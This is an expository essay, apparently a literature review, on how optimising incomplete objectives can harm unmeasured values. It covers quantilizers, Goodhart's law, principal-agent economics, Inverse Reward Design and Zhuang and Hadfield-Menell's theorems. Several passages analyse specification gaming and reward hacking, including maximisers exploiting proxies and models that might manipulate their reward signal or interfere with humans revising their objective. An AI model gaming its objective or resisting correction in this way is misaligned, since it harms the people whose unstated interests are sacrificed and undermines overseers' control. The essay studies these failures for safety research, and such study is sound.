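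Suppose a human trader is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans, and one of them causes a crash that costs other people a million euros. Copying the trader has an expected cost of 1,000 euros. If the crash plan also earns the most, a maximiser will choose it every time and cost other people a million euros. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it causes a crash one time in a hundred, and the expected cost is 10,000 euros.

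This is ten times the cost of copying the trader, and Taylor proved that it can't be more. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. So if c is a cost that is never negative, then

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the base distribution].

The proof holds whatever c measures, whether crashes, noise or something nobody has thought of, as long as people rarely cause it. Earlier versions of the warning had no such guarantee.

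A lower q gets a better score but also permits more harm. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws on to the extent that it is more powerful. The bound allows this. If q is 0.001, for example, the trader's quantilizer always picks the crash plan.

MIRI also reported that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, if a harm takes three steps and a person takes each step one time in ten, independently of the others, the harm happens once in a thousand times. But if each step makes up the top tenth of the options at that point, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth one step at a time will certainly take all three. The harm is then a thousand times as likely, even though each step is only ten times as likely.

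Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He wrote true performance as U + I, where U is the reward the designer stated and I is everything the designer left out. The agent has a set of human demonstrations in which the average of I is at least −k. If I is never above zero, meaning that what the designer left out can only hide harm, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q.

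The guarantee fails if I can also be large and positive. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally common plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the ten plans with the highest stated reward have a hidden harm of 9. The average of I is zero, so the demonstrations look fine, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always does 9 units of hidden harm. Multiplying the benefit and harm by a thousand leaves the average at zero but makes the loss a thousand times larger.

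Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to cross a hill but was rewarded for moving to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He compared quantilizers with agents that maximised the stated reward and with agents that imitated human demonstrations. He had 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

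In all three tasks, the maximisers exploited the stated reward and did badly at what the designer wanted, and the quantilizers beat them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitating people at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments are good evidence against maximising a bad proxy, but rather weak evidence for quantilizing it instead of copying people. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

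### When the proxy itself goes to an extreme

In January 2016 Taylor presented quantilizers again, this time as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. People had used that name for several failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated them into four types, expanding on an earlier post by Garrabrant.

In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Selecting the highest proxy value also selects for a large error, so the result will be worse than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is fairly mild, because in their simple model a higher proxy value still means a better result on average.

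*Extremal Goodhart* can be much worse. Optimisation pushes the world into a region where the relationship people observed between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that was too simple from the start. Suppose the goal is x − x²/100, and people have seen only values of x between 0 and 5. The second term is at most 0.25 in that range, so x looks like an excellent proxy. But the goal peaks at 25 when x = 50, returns to zero at x = 100 and falls to −200 at x = 200.

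The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relationship differs beyond some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Anyone who estimates storm damage from its readings may do well for years and then be badly wrong about the strongest winds.

Russell's sentence describes variables missing from the objective going to extremes, while extremal Goodhart describes the proxy itself going to an extreme, which can happen even if the objective leaves nothing out. The two can occur together, as in the earlier example of speed and quiet. Someone who watched only while spare resources were raising speed would conclude that more speed always makes things better. That stops being true when the shared limit begins to bind and further gains in speed reduce quiet.

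Manheim and Garrabrant claim only that worlds with extreme proxy values "may be very different" from ordinary ones. They add that the effects depend on how much optimising power people apply, which is why they thought the problem especially serious for AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because it involves a sharp change as a system becomes more powerful, which the system's typical outputs don't reveal beforehand.

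El-Mhamdi and Hoang later made some of this more precise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which returns to the simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest proxy values go with lower values of the goal. Even random error can therefore make optimisation harmful if huge errors are common enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

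### Paying for half the work

Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who can measure only some of an employee's work. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may therefore neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, an employee puts effort into several kinds of work, and more effort on one can make effort on another harder. Paying more for one kind can therefore make another less attractive.

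A small version shows how this works. A teacher spends a hours a week on test preparation and b hours on curiosity. Without a bonus she is happy to spend 20 hours on each. Let x and y be the hours above 20 that she spends on each task (negative if she spends fewer), and let the burden of departing from her preferred week, in euros, be

½x² + ½y² + gxy.

The number g measures how far the two tasks draw on the same energy. At g = 0, they tire her separately. At g = 1, the burden equals ½(a + b − 40)², so she cares only about her total hours and will divide them however the school asks.

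The school now pays her 6 euros for each hour's worth of test preparation. She adds hours to each task until the burden of one more, measured in euros, equals the pay for it. This means x + gy = 6 for test preparation and y + gx = 0 for curiosity, unless the hours spent on curiosity reach zero first. Suppose the value to the pupils is √a + √b, so that both tasks matter and each extra hour of either adds less than the one before.

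| | Test preparation | Curiosity | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | 8.94 |
| Bonus, g = 0 | 26 | 20 | 9.57 |
| Bonus, g = 0.5 | 28 | 16 | 9.29 |
| Bonus, g = 1 | 46 | 0 | 6.78 |

At g = 0 the bonus doesn't affect curiosity. At g = 0.5 the teacher takes four hours from curiosity, but the pupils are still better off than without the bonus, ignoring its cost. Once g is above about 0.86, she spends no time on curiosity. At g = 1 even a bonus of one cent an hour has this result, because she has no reason to spend an hour on curiosity if the same hour could earn something.

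The model thus gives a condition under which unmeasured work takes an extreme value, which Russell's sentence did not. Under other conditions, unmeasured work falls only a little or stays the same. The result depends on how strongly the tasks compete, which an employer could try to find out.

Holmström and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work. At g = 1 the school does best to drop the bonus, because the teacher will then go back to 20 hours of each task. This remedy depends on her being willing to do some of both for their own sake, so it does not carry over to software, which has no sensible habits to fall back on when it has no objective.

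### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, made the comparison between employees and AI systems explicit. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can specify what should happen in every situation that might arise. They argued that reward functions have the same defect, and that designers get them wrong "unintentionally and unavoidably".

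Economists' explanations for gaps in contracts were also used to explain gaps in rewards. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) lists the parallels. Designers, like people who draw up contracts, can think of only so much, and thinking of more takes time and effort. Some of what they want may be impossible to implement as a reward. They may also leave a gap on purpose, because they plan to revise the reward later or expect somebody else to complete it.

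This is a better reason to expect subset proxies than carelessness. Even a careful, well-paid designer will stop looking for omissions at some point, because the next one takes more effort to find than it seems to be worth.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explained why gaps in human contracts do less damage than one might fear. People read a contract alongside law and custom, which supply terms that nobody wrote down. A removal worker knows to walk around the vase, and if she breaks it, she can't defend herself by saying that the contract mentions only boxes. So leaving the vase out of the instructions amounts to indifference only if the agent reads them without this background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do.

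Relying on customs to fill the gaps in an objective is a different remedy from writing a longer one, and it shifts the warning from incomplete objectives to agents that pursue them literally. People already rely on incomplete objectives when, for example, they hire a removal firm. However, customs help least where an agent can do things that people never could, because nobody has had occasion to form a custom about them.

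### Lava on the map

A year earlier, Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Russell and Anca Dragan had tested a way for an agent to read a reward function less literally. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed that the agent should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and take those situations into account.

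The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used a simulated environment called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward function that leads an agent sensibly to a target on maps with grass and dirt paths. The agent then has to cross a new map that also contains lava, which the reward function doesn't cover. The experiments compared an agent that took the reward function literally with agents that inferred which other reward functions the designer might have meant and then planned cautiously. In a harder version, the agents received only numerical readings that depended on the terrain type, not the type itself.

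The literal agent would walk through lava when that route earned more reward, and the cautious agents did so less often. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the method as able to avoid negative side effects "to some degree".

The inference works because the original maps contained no lava. The same reward function would have worked equally well on those maps whatever the designer thinks of lava, so it leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as before. The agent can still learn a good deal from it about grass and dirt, which the designer did consider.

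Suppose each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 5 steps, two of them on lava, and the way around takes 9. The agent thinks each step on lava may be worth −10, 0 or +10 points to the designer. A literal agent gives lava a value of zero, so it compares −5 with −9 and crosses the lava. A cautious agent looks at the worst case, in which the direct route scores −25, and goes around.

Uncertainty alone would not have made the agent go around. If the three values are equally likely, their average is zero, and an agent that goes by the average will take the direct route, as the literal agent does. To go around, it must either be averse to risk or have some reason to think that unfamiliar things are probably bad. Amodei and colleagues had suggested the latter: an agent that is unsure of its reward function but assumes that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. If −10 has a probability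 of one half and the other two values a quarter each, the direct route scores −10 on average, so the agent goes around.

The drawback of such caution is that the agent would avoid a field of gold just as carefully if the designer had never thought of gold. The method also misses one kind of omission, because it assumes that the reward function produced good behaviour in the situations the designer considered. If the parcel firm's vans were already noisy when the owner chose delivery time as the objective, the agent would infer that the owner didn't mind the noise.

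Lavaland supports the possibility claim with a simulation, where Wiener used fables. It doesn't support Russell's tendency claim, because the literal agent crosses lava only where it lies on the agent's route and has no reason to cross as much lava as possible.

Other remedies soon followed. A survey of them, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), also describes agents that learn a penalty for side effects and may give up a fixed amount of their main reward to avoid them. Other researchers moved from small grids to language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a model trains against a learned proxy for a better measure of quality, and interprets the results with Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. For example, if good answers tend to be long, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the model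 will then write longer answers that are no better. The paper also cautions that its findings may not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

### Which pieces existed by 2019

In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model that combined a list of attributes people care about, an objective that depends on only some of them, and a limited resource that all the attributes share. Each of these was available by 2019, but none of the earlier AI work described here had combined all three.

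The list of attributes was the most familiar part. Lavaland has one, since each type of terrain has its own weight in the reward, and Holmström and Milgrom's employee divides her effort among separate tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the goal as a single number, and Carey does the same for everything the designer left out. A single number is enough to show that a proxy and a goal can diverge, but not which attribute suffers.

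In both the box-moving robot example and Lavaland, the objective covers only some attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Amodei and colleagues for side effects, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* for the premise that engineering and cognitive limits make it intractable to give a robot the complete list of attributes.

AI researchers had not yet put the shared resource into their models. In Lavaland, avoiding lava takes only a few extra steps, and Taylor's bound holds whether or not the harm benefits the agent. Omohundro had argued in words that almost everything competes for matter and energy, and linear programmers had written such limits down since the 1940s. Only the economists had a formal model in which increasing the measured thing could require reducing the unmeasured one, and even there it depended on g. In the 2020 model, the resource limit is a physical constraint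 on which states of the world are possible, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no source for it where they introduce it.

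## What did the theorems of 2020 prove?

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their model at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. They used it to prove a minimum claim, a form of the unlimited-loss claim, and several results about when an incomplete objective does no harm.

### One budget for everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "the human" for the person and "the robot" for any AI system. The human cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J of them to the robot, where J is smaller than L. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy depends only on the J attributes the human named, and it rises with each of them.

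A cost function C represents the shared resource. A state is feasible if its cost is within a fixed limit. C, too, rises strictly with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses some of the resource and letting one get worse frees some. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The robot starts from the present state and changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible set. The human can't predict its route. The only other assumption is that the proxy eventually gets as high as the feasible set allows, or grows without limit if nothing bounds it. The theorems therefore hold for any optimisation algorithm that meets these conditions.

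### Down to the floor

According to Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is short. Suppose the parcel firm's robot maximises speed and settles at a state where quiet is still above its floor. Making the vans slightly louder would free some of the resource, which the robot could spend on speed. The new state would be feasible and score higher. But the robot is supposed to end at the highest feasible score, so it can't have settled at the original state.

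The same argument works for the drivers' health and for anything else the human left out. The swap raises the proxy however little speed it gains and however much quiet it loses, because the proxy doesn't include quiet.

As defined in the discussion of Russell's sentence, v(y) is the best score a system can reach when the unmentioned variable has the value y. The assumptions of Theorem 1 ensure that v falls whenever y rises, so v is highest when y is at its minimum. They exclude the driver who delivers the most parcels after eight hours' sleep, because more sleep helps the objective up to that point, and the colour of the vans, because it has no effect on the objective. Theorem 1 can replace Russell's "often" with "always" because it covers only cases in which raising any unmentioned attribute lowers the best achievable score.

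A conference referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper made much the same point by restating the theorem in plain prose. If moving in some direction always lets an agent gain more elsewhere, the best plan moves as far as possible in that direction. The referee thought the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work", and worried that a hasty reader would overestimate what the paper had shown. That concern is fair, but the proof covers any number of attributes and curves of any shape, which no collection of examples could do.

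Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem "not surprising" and add that the final state may even be optimal. Suppose, for example, that speed and quiet can total at most 8 units and that true utility is their sum. A robot that maximises speed ends with 8 units of speed and no quiet, so true utility is 8, the highest possible.

Readers of the paper made the link to Russell's 2014 comment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite his 2019 book and thank him for advice, but they don't cite the comment. Another referee quoted Russell's sentence as an informal version of the problem and welcomed a formal one. Rohin Shah, who then worked at DeepMind, made the same link in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. He also connected the paper to Omohundro, because the robot takes resources from whatever the human forgot and uses them elsewhere.

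### How low can true utility go?

Theorem 2 concerns the harm, and the earlier example of speed and quiet shows what it adds. In that example, the resource constraint was 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where x is speed and y is quiet. True utility was x + y, and neither variable could go below zero. Now suppose that quiet can be negative, with negative values representing noise that damages people's hearing.

| Floor for quiet | Final speed | Final true utility |
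|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |
| −1,000 | 4.32 | −995.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −1,000 lets the robot gain less than a tenth of a unit of speed. The robot takes that gain anyway, and true utility falls by almost exactly 1,000.

In this example, for any level of true utility, however low, some floor for quiet makes the robot end below it. Theorem 2 generalises this result. For any level u, any proxy that leaves something out, and any attribute it leaves out, there is a number B such that, if the attribute's floor is below B, optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower. This holds for every choice of level, proxy and attribute exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness.

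The theorem starts with a level of utility, and how low an attribute's floor (the lowest value it can take) must be depends on that level. If the floors are already fixed, the loss has a limit, just as a street can only get so loud. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which, taken literally, requires an attribute that can get worse forever. The proofs also appear in a supplement dated June 2020, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, which names compactness as the key criterion. The main paper lists two criteria, the second of which is the low floor, and this makes the theorem harder to misread.

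### What compactness rules out

The condition requires that, for every level u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u is compact. A set of points is *compact* if it contains its own edges and is bounded, meaning that it fits inside a box of finite size. Because U and C are continuous, this set always contains its edges, so it only needs to be bounded.

Whatever minimum we set for the total of speed and quiet, the states that meet it fit into a box. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, because 2 to that power already uses up the whole resource. If the total has to be at least −100, for example, neither can be below about −104.32. With the budget of 8, there is no such box. A speed of one million and a quiet of −999,992 add up to 8, so they satisfy the budget. The robot can keep raising speed and lowering quiet by equal amounts without limit, and true utility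 won't fall.

Compactness leads to a loss through the same swap as in Theorem 1. It guarantees that, among the feasible states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits, if its floor leaves room, and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with true utility of at least u. Since the robot's proxy score eventually gets as high as it can, at some point it exceeds the scores of all those states, and true utility is then below u.

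To prove the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that compactness fails and construct a proxy that needn't do such harm. If some attribute can rise forever while true utility stays above u, they use that attribute alone as the proxy. If some attribute can fall forever while true utility stays above u, they leave it out and build a suitable proxy from all the others. In both cases they describe a path on which the proxy reaches its limit while true utility keeps returning to at least u. So when compactness fails, some incomplete proxy avoids the loss along some path, but a different proxy may still be harmful.

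The referee who restated Theorem 1 did the same for Theorem 2, and it came out as nearly circular: going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless one can go arbitrarily far without doing it. There is something to this complaint, because it is hard to look at a parcel firm and see whether a set in L dimensions is compact. The paper's Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to check, and it uses a quantity called *sensitivity*:

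sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute. The numerator is how fast true utility rises with that level, and the denominator is how fast raising it uses up the resource. Sensitivity is therefore the extra true utility the human gets per unit of resource when a little more is spent on that attribute.

Compactness follows if three conditions hold. First, each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and it approaches zero. Second, each attribute's benefit and resource use don't depend on the levels of the others. Third, every further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the resource.

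Without the last condition, a firm could sometimes increase speed forever without reducing quiet. If the first unit of speed costs 1, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on, all the units together cost only 2, and the firm may have that much to spare. The robot's path doesn't converge in this case, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply either.

The speed and quiet example meets the first two conditions. Raising speed from 2 to 3 uses 4 units of the resource and raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8, so each added unit of resource yields less speed. The example fails the third condition, because raising quiet from −11 to −10 uses only about 0.0005 units. Its losses still have no limit, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

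Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes the losses to "incompleteness and shared resources". Both are present with the budget of 8, yet true utility doesn't fall. A loss also requires the resource to add less true utility where the robot spends it than where the robot took it from, and falling sensitivity ensures that this eventually happens.

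### A feed that overshoots

To illustrate the theorems, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100 in the model. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality.

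Suppose the system starts with a simple chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little, and the proxy is the sum of the two attributes it includes. The table shows one path the robot could take.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
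| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path, following the proxy first takes the system to the best feasible state, with a true utility of 20. After that the proxy is a bad guide, and the last step raises it by only 0.14 while lowering true utility by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve, in which true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and they report an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

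In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell calls this *overoptimization* and compares it with overfitting in machine learning. A system that overfits learns the noise in its training data, so it keeps improving on that data while getting worse on new data. In both cases the system cannot detect the gap between the measured goal and the real one, so it can exploit the gap without trying to cheat.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The set of good feasible states is compact, since no attribute can be above 10 or below −10. But the model also requires cost to rise strictly with every attribute, and squares fall as a negative attribute rises towards zero. The square of −3 is 9, so pushing diversity from 0 down to −3 would use up the resource instead of freeing it. Even if the floor were −10, a robot maximising the proxy would stop at zero.

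The example therefore fits Theorem 1 only if the floors are zero, and it doesn't illustrate unlimited loss. True utility falls from 17 to 14.14, and lower floors would not make it fall further. Even this loss depends on the starting point, because the same robot would have left the designers better off if all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12.

The slip affects only the example. Replacing the squares with powers of two, as in the speed and quiet case, would make the cost function increase everywhere, and the losses would grow as the floors got lower. The example is also invented. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to clickbait, misinformation and addiction on real platforms, but they ran no experiments and didn't measure any platform's attributes or limits.

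### Keeping the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. For these results they keep the compactness assumption and add that U is concave and C convex. Roughly, this means that further improvements add no more value than earlier ones and use at least as many resources.

The simpler change is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. The human builds the proxy from true utility by fixing those attributes at their present values. As long as they stay there, the proxy equals true utility, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. In the recommender example, diversity stays at 6 and well-being at 7, which leaves 15 of the 100 units for the other two attributes. The robot does best by setting each of these to about 2.74, which raises true utility from 17 to 18.48.

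As one referee remarked, this is more a definition than a discovery. The robot is hard to build because it must hold constant every attribute on the complete list, and the human gave it an incomplete objective because that list was too long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this will probably remain hard.

Another referee thought the remedy might be a bad idea even if it were easy, because the world also changes by itself. If a growing tree is part of the environment and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits an environment where only the robot causes change.

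### Changing the objective in time

The other remedy lets the human check the world at regular intervals and then give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off. On its own, this guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently destructive robot could ruin diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

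Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot. It may take resources away from attributes the proxy leaves out, but it spends everything it takes on the attributes in the proxy, and it changes the world no more than it needs to for its gain. Under Theorem 3, the human should then name the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Near the starting state, every increase in such a proxy also increases true utility, because resources move from attributes where they add little utility to attributes where they add more.

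In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. The designers' proxy worked well at first because it contained the two most sensitive attributes, revenue and engagement quality. Their mistake was to keep it after these two had risen above the other two in level and so become less sensitive.

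The human can string together many small improvements by changing the proxy whenever the order of the sensitivities changes. This works only if the robot can't move far between two checks and doesn't interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. Wiener's bottle factory example violates the first condition, because the owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter called it interesting that frequent updates matter in this model even though the robot's changes are reversible.

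The guarantee can stop holding before the system reaches the best state. If the proxy can include only two attributes, the guarantee ends when the three most sensitive attributes tie. This happens, for example, when revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. Some of the resources for well-being could be better used elsewhere, but a robot told to improve revenue and engagement quality might take resources from diversity instead, which would gain nothing.

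Combining the two remedies solves this. At each check, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. In the recommender example, the robot would first trade well-being against revenue until both are at 5.24, which brings true utility to 19.49. Trading diversity against engagement quality then raises true utility to 19.97. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of process converges to the best feasible state.

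The referee who raised the growing tree also objected to how the attributes are chosen. The referee argued that the human must know the true utility function and the cost function to find the most sensitive attributes, and that someone who knew the true utility function could simply give it to the robot. This goes a little too far, because an editor may well know that diversity matters more than another click right now without knowing how much every attribute would matter in every possible state.

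But the editor has to compare all the attributes, including those that will stay out of the proxy. The remedies therefore suit a human who knows what matters but can tell the robot about only a few things at a time. They give no guarantee about an attribute the human hasn't thought of, such as the salt in Dantzig's diet.

The same referee complained that the submitted paper claimed to have found a case where interaction is necessary, although the results show only that it is sufficient. In the published abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call some degree of interactivity "desirable".

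### When the best-looking strategy is probably a bad one

In a separate result published in July 2020, *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues) uses statistics to show how an incomplete objective can lead to a bad outcome. It considers a company whose AI searches a very large number of strategies for the one with the highest return. The paper, which appeared as a preprint in November 2019, and the one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't cite each other.

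The four researchers call some of the strategies unethical, meaning that customers, courts or regulators may punish the company if they find out. Their example comes from a 2018 newspaper report that several British motor insurers quoted noticeably higher prices to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to a John Smith with otherwise identical details. An AI that sets premiums might find such a rule profitable if its objective leaves out the possible fines, lawsuits and boycotts.

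Let η be the proportion of strategies that are unethical. An AI that picked at random would choose an unethical one with probability η. Beale and colleagues want to know the probability p that the strategy with the highest *apparent* return is unethical. They compare the two by dividing the odds of the one by the odds of the other:

Υ = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [η/(1 − η)]

If 5 per cent of the strategies are unethical and this ratio is 10, the AI will choose an unethical one about 35 per cent of the time.

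The ratio exceeds 1 because the AI's objective omits the penalties for unethical strategies. If these strategies are about as profitable as the others after penalties, they appear more profitable on average when the penalties are left out. Their apparent returns are usually also more spread out, because the penalties vary.

A slightly higher average return can make unethical strategies much more likely to have very high returns. Suppose the apparent returns of ethical strategies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unethical strategies follow the same distribution but with a mean of 0.5. An unethical strategy is then about 3 times as likely as an ethical one to return more than 2, and about 7 times as likely to return more than 4. The more strategies the AI tries, the higher a return has to be to win, and the larger the share of unethical strategies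 among those with returns that high. As the number of strategies grows, the probability of an unethical choice approaches 1, however small η is.

But it approaches 1 slowly. In numerical experiments with normal distributions, the odds ratio grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of strategies.

If returns have fat tails, so that enormous returns are rare but not vanishingly rare, the probability stays below 1. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a return above x is x^(−ν). If unethical returns are larger by a factor of 1 + γ, an unethical strategy is (1 + γ)^ν times as likely as an ethical one to exceed any high value. This number doesn't grow as the value gets higher, and it is also the limit of the odds ratio. For ν = 7, it is about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. If 5 per cent of strategies are unethical, the AI would choose an unethical one about 7 per cent of the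 time in the first case and 47 per cent in the second.

The harm arises differently in the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the robot is certain to take resources from the attributes that the human left out. The company's AI chooses among strategies that already exist, without taking anything from anyone to raise its score. The worst strategies have an unfair advantage because part of their cost is missing from the objective. The hotel example in the discussion of edge instantiation depends on having a reason to expect strange plans to score better than ordinary ones, and the missing cost is such a reason for unethical plans.

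The result also concerns how often the AI chooses an unethical strategy, not how unethical that strategy is. The AI may well choose a mildly unethical strategy and ignore far worse ones. Beale and colleagues mention that one could study "shades of red", their term for strategies with larger or smaller penalties, but they don't derive where the chosen strategy would lie. So their principle doesn't predict that anything ends at an extreme value. It does give a probability where Russell wrote only "often", though the number depends on quantities that would have to be estimated for each company.

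Beale and colleagues suggest how a regulator could estimate the share of an AI's available strategies that are unethical. Inspecting every strategy would cost too much, but the regulator can rank a sample by apparent return and examine those at the top. If 35 of the best 100 are unethical and the odds ratio is 10, then about 5 per cent of all strategies are unethical. The regulator also learns which unethical strategies the AI is most likely to use. Beale and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the precision of such estimates, and would prefer the company to include the penalties in the objective from the start.

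The main calculation treats the strategies as independent draws. Real strategies that resemble each other often have similar returns, so a million variations on one pricing rule amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. And because "unethical" here means "liable to be punished", a harmful strategy counts as ethical if nobody will ever penalise the company for it. An insurer could include every possible fine in its objective and still overcharge people who will never find out.

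## Which assumptions do the results need, and what have later theorems changed?

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on a swap in which the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute and uses the freed resource to raise its proxy. This swap is always possible only because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that cost rises strictly with every attribute. Nothing else in the proof pushes an unmentioned attribute down, so the claim that these attributes fall to their minimum depends on that assumption.

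### Attributes that don't compete

Suppose the parcel firm's customers like a polite greeting, which takes no time and costs no money. Politeness can be anything from 0 to 5 and doesn't appear in the cost function. Making the drivers ruder frees no resources to make them quicker, so politeness can't be swapped for speed. A robot that maximises speed still reduces quiet to zero and raises speed to about 4.25, but politeness can end up anywhere in its range. If true utility is the sum of speed, quiet and politeness, it ends up between about 4.25 and 9.25.

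Some attributes rise with the proxy. If the firm delivers fish whose freshness depends only on travel time, a robot that maximises speed also maximises freshness, even though freshness isn't part of its objective. The 2020 model rules this out, because in that model lowering any one attribute and leaving the others unchanged always gives a feasible state. Here the only way to make the fish less fresh is to drive more slowly. But if the vans have refrigerators that draw power from the engine, the robot can again gain speed by giving up freshness, so it has a reason to switch them off.

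Economists call two tasks *substitutes* if effort on one makes the other more burdensome, and *complements* if it makes the other less burdensome. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) discusses this distinction alongside the 2020 model. The teacher with a bonus for test preparation neglected curiosity when the tasks were substitutes (g > 0). When they are complements, at g = −0.5, the same bonus raises test preparation from 20 hours to 28 and curiosity from 20 to 24, even though the school left curiosity out of its objective. The value to the pupils rises from 8.94 to 10.19.

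The theorem is still useful when lowering some attributes frees nothing the robot can use. The swap works on one attribute at a time, so quiet goes to its floor whatever happens to politeness. The theorem then supports a narrower claim, that an unmentioned attribute ends at its floor if lowering it always frees something the robot can use for its proxy. Applying this claim requires checking each thing people care about. Omohundro's argument suggests that most things that take up land, energy or matter will meet the condition, but qualities of a single piece of work may not. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, point out that effort put into reasoning can improve both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer, so an evaluation that measures one of them may help the other too.

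### Why compactness is a poor test for harm

Even where the theorem applies, pushing an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily harmful. To show harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume compactness, which requires that the feasible states above any given level of true utility fit inside a bounded region. Neth (preprint June 2026, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

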